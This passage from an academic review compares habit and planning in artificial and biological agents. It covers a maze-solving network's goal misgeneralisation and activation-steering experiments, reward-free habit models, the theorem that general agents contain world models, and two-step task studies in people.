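Experiments on artificial networks avoid this dispute. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project that Turner supervised, studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. The network receives an image of the maze and chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to stay put. In training, reaching the cheese ended the episode and earned a reward of 10. The cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, so training rewarded going to the cheese and going to the top right about equally.

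Mini and colleagues then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze. This is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations seen in training and those met later. They examined 5,239 mazes with a fork where the route to the cheese and the route to the top-right corner separate. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In many of the others it found its way towards the corner, as if the cheese weren't there. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit, after a distribution shift, of a goal other than the one training was meant to instil. (An agent that runs past a coin when someone moves it is another well-known case.)

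The network's choice between cheese and corner was partly predictable. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict it from the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and along the maze's path. On mazes not used for fitting, the model was right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the model made a little over a third fewer errors.

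The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese affected the agent's choice even after the researchers accounted for walking distance. An agent comparing the lengths of two routes should choose based on how far it has to walk, even if the cheese is just behind a wall. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it, which is close to what shard theory describes.

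The researchers also looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. By inspecting them, the researchers found 11 channels with high values at the place corresponding to the cheese. To check what these channels do, the researchers replaced the channels' values with those from a different maze and recorded whether the network's preferred move at the fork changed. Over 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's position, along with a little other information.

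When the researchers set just one of the 32,768 activations at this depth to +5.5, the network often walked to the corresponding spot instead of to the real cheese. This worked less well for spots far from the usual path to the top right. They measured how well an edit worked by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 for edits to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must track it too.

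The researchers also intervened on the two goals separately. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the network was running made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, though adding it had no effect. Adding a "top-right vector", made in a similar way, drew the network further into the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects at once. Shard theorists would expect this, since the two goals behave like separate influences.

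These results are better evidence for several context-dependent goals than for habits. The network navigates mazes it has never seen, including to a place that the experimenters chose by editing one number, so it cannot be relying on a memorised turn for each corner. It might compare routes, or it might have learned a procedure that produces the next move without evaluating where any move leads. The interventions don't show which, because they changed the destination and not how the network finds a route.

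The results also support shard theory less than they first appear to. Whether the network goes to the cheese or the corner, one can say that the shard for that goal was stronger. If one can add another influence after every surprise, the theory will fit almost any behaviour. The maze results do rule out a network with one fixed goal, and one that chooses between two goals at random. But neural networks often learn responses that depend on context, so one could accept all of Mini and colleagues' findings without adopting the idea of shards. The researchers also chose their three distances after comparing several candidates on the network's behaviour, although the pattern mostly held in more than a dozen networks trained with other cheese regions.

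Udell sets a harder standard, which is to use the training rewards to predict, before training, what values an agent will learn. For this network, that would mean predicting how near the cheese must be for the network to turn away from the corner, and how that distance would change if the training region were 10 × 10 squares. Such predictions are especially important because, according to Udell, shards that negotiated perfectly would together behave much like a single agent maximising a utility function. A theory that covers everything from a baby's grasp to a utility maximiser needs to predict which of them a given training run will produce. Udell thinks the attempt will probably fail, but that the rival theories have little support either.

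### Learned values or mere repetition

Psychologists can make firmer predictions because they have written their theories of habit as equations, but they disagree about what a habit stores. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes the model-free account, in which a habit depends on a cached value. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, propose instead that taking an action directly strengthens the tendency to repeat it, whatever the outcome.

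The idea is old. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* notes that Thorndike, best known for his law about reward, also stated a law of exercise, by which people tend to repeat past actions regardless of reward.

In its simplest form, the rule for a habit's strength $H$ is

$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha\,(1 - H)$$

when the agent takes the action, and $H \leftarrow H - \alpha H$ when it takes a different one. Here $\alpha$ is again the learning rate, but the reward $r$ does not appear. Suppose an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 presses a lever 20 times and earns a reward of 1 each time. The lever then stops paying, and something keeps the agent pressing for another 20 trials.

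| Presses so far | Reward for the latest 20 presses | Cached value | Habit strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 each | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0 each | 0.11 | 0.99 |

As long as every press is rewarded, the cached-value and habit accounts give the same numbers. After the rewards stop, the cached value falls sharply while the habit gets stronger.

A rule that ignores reward would be useless by itself, since it would strengthen mistakes as readily as successes. In the model, a goal-directed system chooses actions by value, and the habit system strengthens whatever actions the agent takes often. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues illustrate this in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* with a simulation in which action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is. After 1,000 trials, the reward probabilities swap. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is now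 better, but the habit system keeps favouring A long after the swap and changes only once the agent has been choosing B consistently. The agent acts on a weighted mixture of the two systems, in which the goal-directed system loses weight as the habit grows and regains it after the swap.

According to *Habits without Values*, this model reproduces the insensitivity to devaluation seen in rats and the effect of different reward schedules on how fast habits form. It also explains why people and animals in repeated-choice experiments tend to repeat their previous choice, whether or not it was rewarded. Miller and colleagues conclude from anatomical evidence that model-free and model-based value both belong to the goal-directed system. Habitual and goal-directed behaviour depend on clearly separable brain circuits, but signals of both kinds of value mostly appear in the same regions, which support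 goal-directed behaviour.

Watson and colleagues had objected that the repetition account lacked direct experimental evidence. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues tested it in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024). People usually choose the better option more often, which makes the effects of frequency and value hard to separate. The researchers therefore trained volunteers over several days on two tasks, one that varied frequency and value independently and one that had no external rewards. The more often people had made a choice in training, the stronger their habit was in the test. This kind of habit had little relation to the researchers' value-based measures of habit. It also did not match the volunteers' reports of their habits in daily life, so it may not be what people ordinarily mean by the word.

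Other findings also support this view. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports that people learned habitual action sequences through repetition alone, and that more repetitions produced a stronger habit. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* cites a study of dopamine, which researchers usually link to reward prediction errors. In one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, the dopamine signal instead tracked the difference between the action the animal took and the expected action.

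But people also seem to use cached values. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* uses a task that separates cached values from planned sequences of actions, and finds that people use both. It concludes that "habit" probably covers several strategies, which seems the safest reading of the human data.

The two-action agent fits neither account exactly. It needs reward, not just repetition, to form a habit, but it does not store how much reward the habit brings. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, is closer to the law of exercise.

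Behaviour that looks habitual may also come from planning. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* describes simulated animals that only plan, but that sort their experiences into separate situations. Such an animal might treat the place where the food made it ill as a different situation from the one with the lever, and keep pressing because its model still predicts that food from the lever is good. A rat or a network that ignores devaluation could therefore be planning with a model that separates situations that belong together.

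### Habit with a short memory

In 2025 Anne Collins extended the repetition account in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Collins argues that when people appear to learn gradually from reward, they may not be computing values at all. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025), a write-up of a talk by Collins, describes two parallel processes. Working memory quickly registers whether an action succeeded, but it holds little and forgets fast. The other process slowly strengthens the link between a situation and whatever the person did in it, whether or not it was correct.

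Suppose someone has to learn by trial and error which key goes with each of several pictures. At first, the person relies on working memory for pictures that came up recently, while a slower process strengthens the habit of pressing whichever key was pressed, right or wrong. If working memory leads the person to the correct key eight times out of ten, the slow process strengthens that key eight times and the wrong keys only twice. The person forms a good habit even though the slow process never registered which answers were correct. To an observer, it looks as if the person gradually learned a higher value for the correct key.

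The main evidence comes from the mistakes people make when they have too many items to learn at once for working memory to keep up. A standard reinforcement learning model predicts that people will avoid a response that has failed, because its value has dropped. Under a heavy load, they did not avoid it. They would behave this way if only the slow process were left, since it strengthens the link between an item and a response after an error just as it does after a success. However, a learner that computed values but ignored outcomes that were worse than expected might make the same mistakes, so the pattern is stronger evidence against the standard model than against the idea that people learn values at all.

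Two other studies question whether people keep a running average of their rewards. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, people repeatedly chose among four keys that paid between 1 and 100 points. When the researchers simplified the automatically discovered program that modelled these choices, they found that it could replace the chosen key's old value with the latest reward, as a short-term memory would, instead of adjusting it gradually as it had seemed to. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) fitted flexible models containing neural networks to a large set of human choices, and found that successful models need several independent memory variables that carry detailed information about the past. Both results fit the working-memory part of Collins's account but offer less support for the habit part. A learner with the detailed memory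 in the second study's models can draw on more than the last few outcomes and fixed reactions.

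## The view that capable agents must learn a world model

Habits work well as long as an agent meets similar situations and has the same goal in them. Some researchers argue that an agent that succeeds at many different goals cannot rely on habits alone. It must have learned what its actions lead to, they argue, even if nobody trained it with an explicit world model. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proved a version of this claim.

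### Why stored responses might run out

The simplest argument is based on limited memory. According to *What Environment Properties Select Agents for World Modeling*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a small pool of stored responses is enough only if the agent can find good behaviour in new situations by interpolating between those responses. Otherwise it needs a stored response for every situation, which an infinite table could hold but a network with limited memory could not.

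Counting goals can make this argument look stronger than it is. An environment with 20 states has 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, goals of the form "visit these ten states in this order", if states may repeat. But the agent only ever has to head for the next state on its list. A table with one move for each pair of current state and target state has 400 entries, and it covers all 10 trillion goals if the agent keeps track of its place in the list.

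The 400 entries in the table of routes are not enough when the agent has to choose between courses of action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a broken machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot should look for the engineer if repairs usually go wrong, and try the repair if engineers are hard to find. The better choice depends on how likely each course is to succeed, which the table doesn't contain.

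### Brooks's opposing claim

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took a different view in the 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation", proposing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from a continuous loop of sensing and acting. For example, a robot can follow a wall by turning towards it when a sensor reads more than 20 centimetres and away when it reads less. This robot needs no map and adjusts at once if someone moves the wall, whereas a robot relying on an old map might drive into it.

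Brooks was arguing against a particular kind of model. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes him describing traditional AI as expecting a one-to-one correspondence between the world and the system's representation of it. He also says that critics often took his 1991 essay to reject representation altogether.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that progress since then has largely supported Brooks's view, because agents trained without a world model now handle a wide range of tasks. But Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) note in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that Brooks's argument leaves open the possibility that these agents learned a world model anyway.

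The maintenance robot's sensors can show it where the machine is, but not how often a repair would succeed. If the robot has to commit to one option before trying either, that information must come from somewhere else, such as its training.

### The theorem

Older theorems sound similar but prove less. "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" (Conant and Ashby, 1970) contains one such theorem. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that a certain kind of ideal controller follows a deterministic policy, one that involves no chance, so even a controller that did the same thing in every state would count as a "model". Savage's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if it had beliefs about the world, but those beliefs need not be true.

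Richens and colleagues wanted a result about the real environment, which they assume has finitely many states and at least two actions. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, though perhaps not reliably, and that the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes. Their agent sees exactly which state it is in and follows a deterministic policy.

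The agent receives a goal and then acts. A simple goal is to reach some state, or to take some action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, and the depth $n$ is the number of simple goals in it. A goal can also consist of alternative sequences, as with the maintenance robot, and its depth is then the depth of the longest one.

The last ingredient is the failure rate $\delta$. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must reach it at least 72% of the time.

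Under these assumptions, anyone who knows the agent's policy can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability. For any depth greater than 1, the error is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a transition happens half the time, the agent's failure rate is 0.1 and goals go up to depth 51, the numerator is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45. The error is at most the square root of 0.5/45, or about 0.105, so the estimate lies between roughly 0.39 and 0.61. The table gives the limit on the error for other depths and for a much less reliable agent.

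| Goal depth | Largest error, failure rate 0.1 | Largest error, failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| 501 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 5,001 | 0.011 | 0.032 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must still encode accurate transition probabilities if it does so for very long goals. But for a rare transition, with a probability of 0.01, the error at a goal depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1 can be as large as 0.021, about twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore be this competent without having learned that the event ever happens.

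The theorem makes no assumption about the agent's architecture or training. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This does not rule out producing a general agent with a model-free training method, as long as the method also produces a world model.

### How choices reveal probabilities

In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a stiff door opens when the agent pushes it. The agent can start by pressing a red button, which wins if the door opens at most $k$ times in the next 25 pushes, or a blue button, which wins if it opens more than $k$ times. Each push counts as two steps of the goal, one for going to the door and pushing it and one for the outcome, so the goal has a depth of 51 including the button press.

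Once the agent has pressed a button, it can't influence how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which outcome to bet on. The observer repeats the offer for different values of $k$ and notes the value at which the agent switches from blue to red. For a door that opens half the time, the chances are as follows.

| $k$ | Door opens at most $k$ times (red) | Door opens more than $k$ times (blue) |
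|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 11 | 0.345 | 0.655 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 0.655 | 0.345 |
| 14 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

At $k = 11$, an agent that pressed red would have only 53% of the best possible chance. A failure rate of 0.1 requires at least 90%, so the agent must press blue. From $k = 13$ onward, it must press red. It therefore switches at 12 or 13, and the observer divides that number by 25 to get an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. The error is much smaller than the theorem's bound of 0.105, because the general formula has to cover every probability and failure rate.

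The observer can repeat this for every state, action and outcome to reconstruct the whole transition function without seeing the agent's weights or activations. The proof requires the agent to be competent only on bets of this kind, which are a tiny fraction of all possible goals.

### Why short-sighted agents escape

The argument fails for an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. Suppose the agent wants a door to be open at the next step and can push or pull. If it pushes, an observer can tell that pushing works at least as often as pulling, but not whether the chances of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

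Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of even a perfect short-sighted agent reveal nothing about the size of any single probability. In an environment where every action has the same effect, any choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are consistent with every possible value of $P$. Repeated attempts let an observer estimate the probability, because the agent has to compare the door's reliability with a threshold that the observer sets. The agent with two levers is short-sighted in this sense because its trials end after a single press, and it only needs to know which lever is better to choose perfectly.

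Looking further ahead is not enough if the agent has just one goal. Harwood and colleagues calculated how much an observer learns about the environment from the policy of an agent that maximises a single reward over many steps. They assumed that the observer initially considers all environments equally likely. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ ways to assign one action to each state. Each is the best policy in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is optimal provides 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46, bits of information.

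An optimal agent with one goal can contain very little information about its world. Twenty habits, one for each state, contain 46 bits in total, whereas a complete description of the environment would take infinitely many bits because the probabilities are real numbers.

### A test on agents that plan

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The method still worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates.

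However, these agents were model-based and planned with the model they had learned. The experiment shows that if an agent has a world model, an observer can recover it from the agent's choices alone. It does not show whether agents trained without a world model acquire one in practice, which depends partly on how varied their training is.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, dropped the assumptions that the agent is deterministic and sees everything. With a randomised agent, the observer looks for the value of $k$ at which red becomes the more likely choice. This requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would always have at least half the best possible chance, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee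 is also weaker. For a transition that happens half the time, with a failure rate of 0.1 and 25 attempts, the largest error is about 0.19 instead of 0.105.

More strangely, the same guarantee holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all states look identical to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. With no time limit, an agent that moves at random will eventually push the door 25 times, so only its first action requires any knowledge.

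Cifuentes suggests that the result might not hold if the agent had to be quick. It does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes, because an agent to which everything looks the same then doesn't need to know anything about the hidden states.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler bets are enough. Suppose a perfect agent would rather bet that the door stays shut once than that it opens once. Then $P$, the probability that the door opens, is at most 0.5. If the agent would also rather bet that the door opens once than that it stays shut twice in a row, $P$ is at least $(1-P)^2$, so $P$ is at least 0.38. Together, the two choices narrow $P$ to between 0.38 and 0.5.

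*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also covers randomised agents and hidden states, and requires good performance only on average over a range of tasks. Nayebi concludes that an agent that can't see everything needs a memory that works like a belief about what it can't see, such as which of two identical corridors it entered. Cifuentes's randomly moving agent doesn't need this, presumably because being lost never makes it do worse on its goals.

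### Containing a world model without planning with it

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they proved the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof holds even for an agent that uses a table of stored responses, so it does not support the argument that an agent this competent must plan to choose well.

In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agent uses the 400-entry table to get from any state to any other. It also needs to know which button to press for each of the 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, at every value of $k$ from 0 to 25, which adds 52,000 entries. If an engineer fills in these entries correctly, the agent has a failure rate of 0 on every bet in the proof, and the observer can recover the transition probabilities from it. But the agent never compares possible futures when it chooses. Its 52,400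 entries are habits, and any planning took place when the engineer filled in the table.

A neural network could easily store a table of this size, so the argument from memory doesn't rule one out. The argument is strong only for an agent that achieves most of the goals the proof doesn't use. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no network could store an answer to each. The network would have to store something more compact, perhaps the transition probabilities, and calculate its answers from that.

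This makes planning more plausible for a very general agent, but the theorem does not imply that such an agent plans. The network might use shortcuts that work for most goals. For the door, it could store a single number, the door's reliability, and press red whenever $k$ is large enough. It would then be using a compact world model without searching through possible courses of action.

Some of the disagreement comes from the term "world model". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use it for anything from a learned simulator to an ordinary policy. Zhu distinguishes a policy from a forward dynamics model, which predicts what follows from an action. The table of 52,400 habits is only a policy. It cannot return the next state for a given state and action, so an outsider has to infer that state from the agent's answers to many bets. A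 planner needs the prediction when it chooses an action. The theorem therefore establishes a world model only in the informational sense.

The theorem also can't show that an agent lacks a world model. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might have an accurate world model but plan badly, in which case its choices would reflect only part of that model.

The theorem also covers only agents that can achieve new goals in an unchanged environment. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a similar result for agents that adapt to many distribution shifts, which also need to know what causes what. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together. An agent that knows how its actions affect the pair can achieve any goal involving them. It needs to know which one triggers the other only if someone might disconnect one of them.

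### What evidence of planning would need

As Fodor's theory implies, a network that plans should represent the predicted outcomes it is comparing. These should include the outcomes of some courses of action it later rejects, because a network that represents only its next few moves might be following a stored plan.

Finding such predictions with a probe is not enough to show that the agent has a world model. Researchers train the probe on examples labelled with the right answer, so, as Richens and colleagues note, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or spread across both.

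An intervention is more informative. As in Davies's test for a common cause, researchers can change the network's prediction for one transition and check whether its choices change to match in every task that depends on that transition. The table of habits would fail because it stores each bet separately. A network that stores one number for the door's reliability would pass, so researchers also need to show that the network compares alternatives. For example, they could improve the predicted outcome of a rejected option and see whether the agent switches to it.

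Richens and colleagues warn that evidence from interventions can become circular, because researchers who expect a network to act sensibly after any intervention are already assuming that it has a causal world model. The warning applies mainly to using interventions to prove that a world model exists. Experiments on how a network uses its predictions, such as those on agents that play Sokoban, can start from predictions that researchers have already found and test whether changing them changes the agent's choice.

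## The view that habit and planning are mixed or differ by degree

Pure habit, in which an agent looks up every response, and pure planning, in which it works out every consequence, are extreme cases. Many researchers who study decisions in people and animals think that brains do some of each, but they disagree about whether habit and planning are separate systems that compete for control or parts of one calculation that can contain more or less of either.

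### Two systems competing for control

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain has one system that plans with a world model and another that relies on cached values. Each system tracks how uncertain its estimates are, and the more reliable one controls the choice, a process researchers call arbitration.

The proposal explains why practice can turn actions into habits. At first the planner is more reliable, because it can work out a good action after seeing only a few times where each action leads, while cached values need many repetitions to become accurate. But a brain cannot search very far ahead, and the errors this causes don't disappear with practice. Suppose the planner's values are always off by about 1 point, while the cached values are off by 8 points on the first day of training and their error halves each day after that. From the fifth day onwards,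 the cached values are more reliable, so they control the choice.

This kind of arbitration does not protect an agent from sudden changes. If a food becomes worthless while the lever is out of reach, the cached value of pressing it is wrong but no more uncertain than before, so the outdated habit system still counts as the more reliable one.

Other researchers treat arbitration between habit and planning as a comparison of planning's benefits with the time and effort it takes. In one set of experiments, people planned more when the stakes were higher, but only in a task where planning earned more than habit.

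The two systems need not take turns. Many models of human choice average their values instead:

$$Q = w\,Q_{\text{plan}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{cache}}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on planning, between 0 and 1. In the example with two levers, the food from L has become worthless, so the planner values L at 0, while its cached value is still 10. Both value R at 6. The average for L is 10 × (1 − $w$), so an agent with a weight above 0.4 switches to R at once. An agent with a weight of 0.3 switches after two presses of L, while an agent with only cached values needs five. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* points out that the formula does not determine whether a person averages two values on every choice or plans on some trials and not on others.

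Planning might also happen before a choice is made. In Dyna, cached values control behaviour, and the planner updates them between choices by replaying and simulating experience. The results of four experiments, some of which gave people a distracting second task, fit this kind of cooperation better than competition between the two systems. A Dyna agent could pass a devaluation test by habit if it had time to update its cached values between learning that the outcome had lost value and being tested.

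### The two-step task

Much of the evidence that people mix habit and planning comes from the two-step task. Each trial starts with a choice between two actions, A and B. Action A leads to room *a* on 70% of trials and to room *b* on 30%, and action B does the reverse. In the room, the person makes a second choice, which may or may not pay. The chances of payment drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so people have to keep track of which room is better.

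Trials with a rare transition help distinguish reliance on cached values from planning. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in room *b*, where A rarely leads, and earns a reward. The reward raises the cached value of A, so an agent that relies on cached values tends to choose A again. A planner concludes that room *b* is good and tends to choose B, which usually leads there.

| Last trial | Cached values favour | Planning favours |
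|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeating | Repeating |
| Common transition, no reward | Switching | Switching |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeating | Switching |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switching | Repeating |

People usually show both patterns at once. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, gave 15 people 270 trials each of a similar task. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice after either kind of transition, but the increase was larger after a common one.

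The task is flawed because planning doesn't increase the reward an agent earns. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* shows this with simulations, as does *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015). In the latter, a simulated planner earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and an agent with cached values earned one on 55.8%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. If people plan less in this task than they could, they may have noticed that planning doesn't increase their reward.

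### Planning a few steps and then relying on habit

Habit and planning can also be parts of the same calculation. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people simulate the first few steps of a course of action and use a cached value for everything after that. They call this "plan-until-habit". If the person looks $k$ steps ahead, and later rewards count as much as early ones, the value of an action is

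$$Q = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k + Q_{\text{cache}}$$

where the $r$ terms are the rewards the person foresees and $Q_{\text{cache}}$ is the cached value of the best action in the state reached after $k$ steps. With a depth of 0, this is pure habit. With a large enough depth, it is pure planning. Programs that play chess have long done something similar, searching some moves ahead and then estimating how good the resulting position is.

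This scheme could explain why rats that were full kept pressing a lever but pulled the chain that came after it much less. If a rat looks one step ahead at the chain, it foresees the food, which is now worth little. At the lever, it foresees only reaching the chain, and the cached value of being there dates from when the rat was hungry.

The two-step task is too short to reveal an intermediate depth of planning at the first choice, so Keramati and colleagues added a third step. People chose twice and ended up in one of four final states. Only one of these held a reward, which moved about every five trials. Each choice led to its usual destination 70% of the time. A rare second transition led to a final state that people would normally reach by starting with the other action. Strategies of different depths therefore lead to different first choices after a rewarded trial.

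| Transitions on the rewarded trial | Full planning (depth 2) | Plan-until-habit (depth 1) | Pure habit (depth 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each choice, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. Both groups showed signs of full planning, though these were stronger in the group with more time. The hurried group relied more on the depth-1 strategy after rewarded trials, but not detectably more after unrewarded ones. In both groups, the model that best fitted the first choices combined depths 2 and 1 and left out pure habit. At the second choice, where only one step remained, habit had an average weight of 0.37 in the group with more time and 0.59 in the hurried group.

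These results also count against the simpler explanation that people stop planning after one step. The first step never brings a reward, so someone who stopped there and had no cached value would have no reason to prefer either action, but the participants did have preferences. The groups were small, though, and the good fit of a mixture does not establish whether each person varied their planning depth from trial to trial.

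A single planning depth may also be too simple, since looking far ahead is useful along some paths and a waste of time along others. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) extends the scheme to cover the direction of the search as well as its depth.

### The successor representation

The successor representation is an intermediate scheme of a different kind. For each action, it records how often the agent can expect to visit each state afterwards, with later visits counting for less. To value an action, the agent multiplies these expected visits by the current reward in each state and adds up the results:

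$$Q(a) = \sum_s M(a,s)\,R(s)$$

$M(a,s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ after action $a$, and $R(s)$ is the reward there. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes $M$ as a compilation of the world model. $M$ discards the individual transitions, just as a cached value discards the individual rewards. The agent can learn $M$ from prediction errors, as it does cached values, but the errors concern visits to states.

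For example, suppose action 1 leads to room X, which holds a reward of 10, and action 2 leads to room Y, which holds 6. For action 1, $M$ is 1 for room X and 0 for room Y, so its value is 1 × 10 + 0 × 6 = 10. The value of action 2 is 6, so the agent chooses action 1.

If the agent learns that the reward in X has dropped to 0, the value of action 1 becomes 1 × 0 + 0 × 6 = 0, and the agent immediately switches to action 2. But if someone swaps the doors, so that action 1 leads to Y and action 2 to X, the agent's stored visits are wrong. It still values action 1 at 10, chooses it and gets 6. The table compares this agent with two others that have been given information about the change but have not yet experienced it.

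| Change | Cached values | Successor representation | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| X drops to 0 | Action 1, gets 0 | Action 2, gets 6 | Action 2, gets 6 |
| Doors swapped | Action 1, gets 6 | Action 1, gets 6 | Action 2, gets 10 |

Experience may not be enough to correct the mistake. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent's value for action 1 is 9.6 after one visit to the wrong room and about 7.4 after ten. It keeps approaching 6 but never falls below it, while the value of action 2 stays at 6. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action will therefore never try action 2. To learn that action 2 now leads to 10, it has to explore occasionally.

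Researchers tested whether people make this pattern of errors. In the first of two experiments, 58 people played 20 short games in which they watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the second and third pictures of each sequence. In some games the researchers had swapped the final rewards, and in others they had swapped which third picture followed each second picture. Participants then rated their preference between the two first pictures. Both changes had the same effect on which first picture was better, so a pure planner would have adjusted equally well to both.

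People adjusted their preferences more when the rewards had changed than when the links had. They still adjusted somewhat to the changed links, which an agent using only the successor representation could not do, and they took longer to answer in those games. A mixture of planning and the successor representation fitted the results best.

The second experiment, in which people moved through the rooms of a castle, added a condition to test whether people simply find links harder to learn than rewards. The links stayed the same, but a large new reward made a different second move the best one. The successor representation fails here too, because its expected visits assume that the agent will keep making its old second move. Fewer people changed their first move than when the existing rewards changed, and about as many did as when the links changed. Since they had only a reward to learn about,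 the difficulty of learning links can't explain the result.

An agent with a successor representation chooses actions using a summary of where its usual behaviour leads and what those outcomes are currently worth. It can pass an ordinary outcome devaluation test, and it can look like a planner in the two-step task. Because its behaviour depends on the current value of outcomes, it does not fit the definition of a habit, but it is not planning either, since the agent never forms alternative courses of action.

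### Sequences that run to the end

Dezfouli and Balleine combine the two systems differently. Their planner can choose single actions or start whole sequences of actions, like the one that takes a driver straight past the dry cleaner's.

This theory can explain the results of the two-step task without cached values. Suppose someone chooses the sequence "A, then the left key", lands in the unusual room and earns a reward. The planner chooses the same sequence again because it led to a reward. The person therefore repeats A after a rare transition, which looks like the effect of a cached value.

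The theories make different predictions about the second key press. If people are running a sequence, they should repeat the second key even when they land in a different room from last time. An agent that chooses afresh in each room has no reason to do so. Dezfouli and Balleine looked at trials where the room had changed and found that people who had just earned a reward and repeated their first choice were more likely to repeat the second key too. A reward alone did not have this effect, so people were not just assuming that a key rewarded in one room would be rewarded in the other.

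*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* found that people use both sequences and cached values, based on a version of this task with different rewards. In the usual task, every success ends in the same picture of money, so someone running a sequence automatically may learn only that it was rewarded. The new version gave between −5 and 5 points, and the final screen indicated the room and choice that had earned them. A planner could then credit the first action that usually leads to that room, even if it had been choosing whole sequences. The 96 participants still tended to repeat a first action that had been followed by a high reward, whatever the transition, which points to cached values. Their second key presses also showed signs of sequences.

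Such an agent is less flexible when its sequences are longer, because it can reconsider only between sequences.

### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues warn that an agent can show the planner's pattern in the two-step task without planning. They simulated a simplified version in which planning increases reward. Common transitions happen 80% of the time, and each room offers only one action. One room gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. The planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for the agent with cached values.

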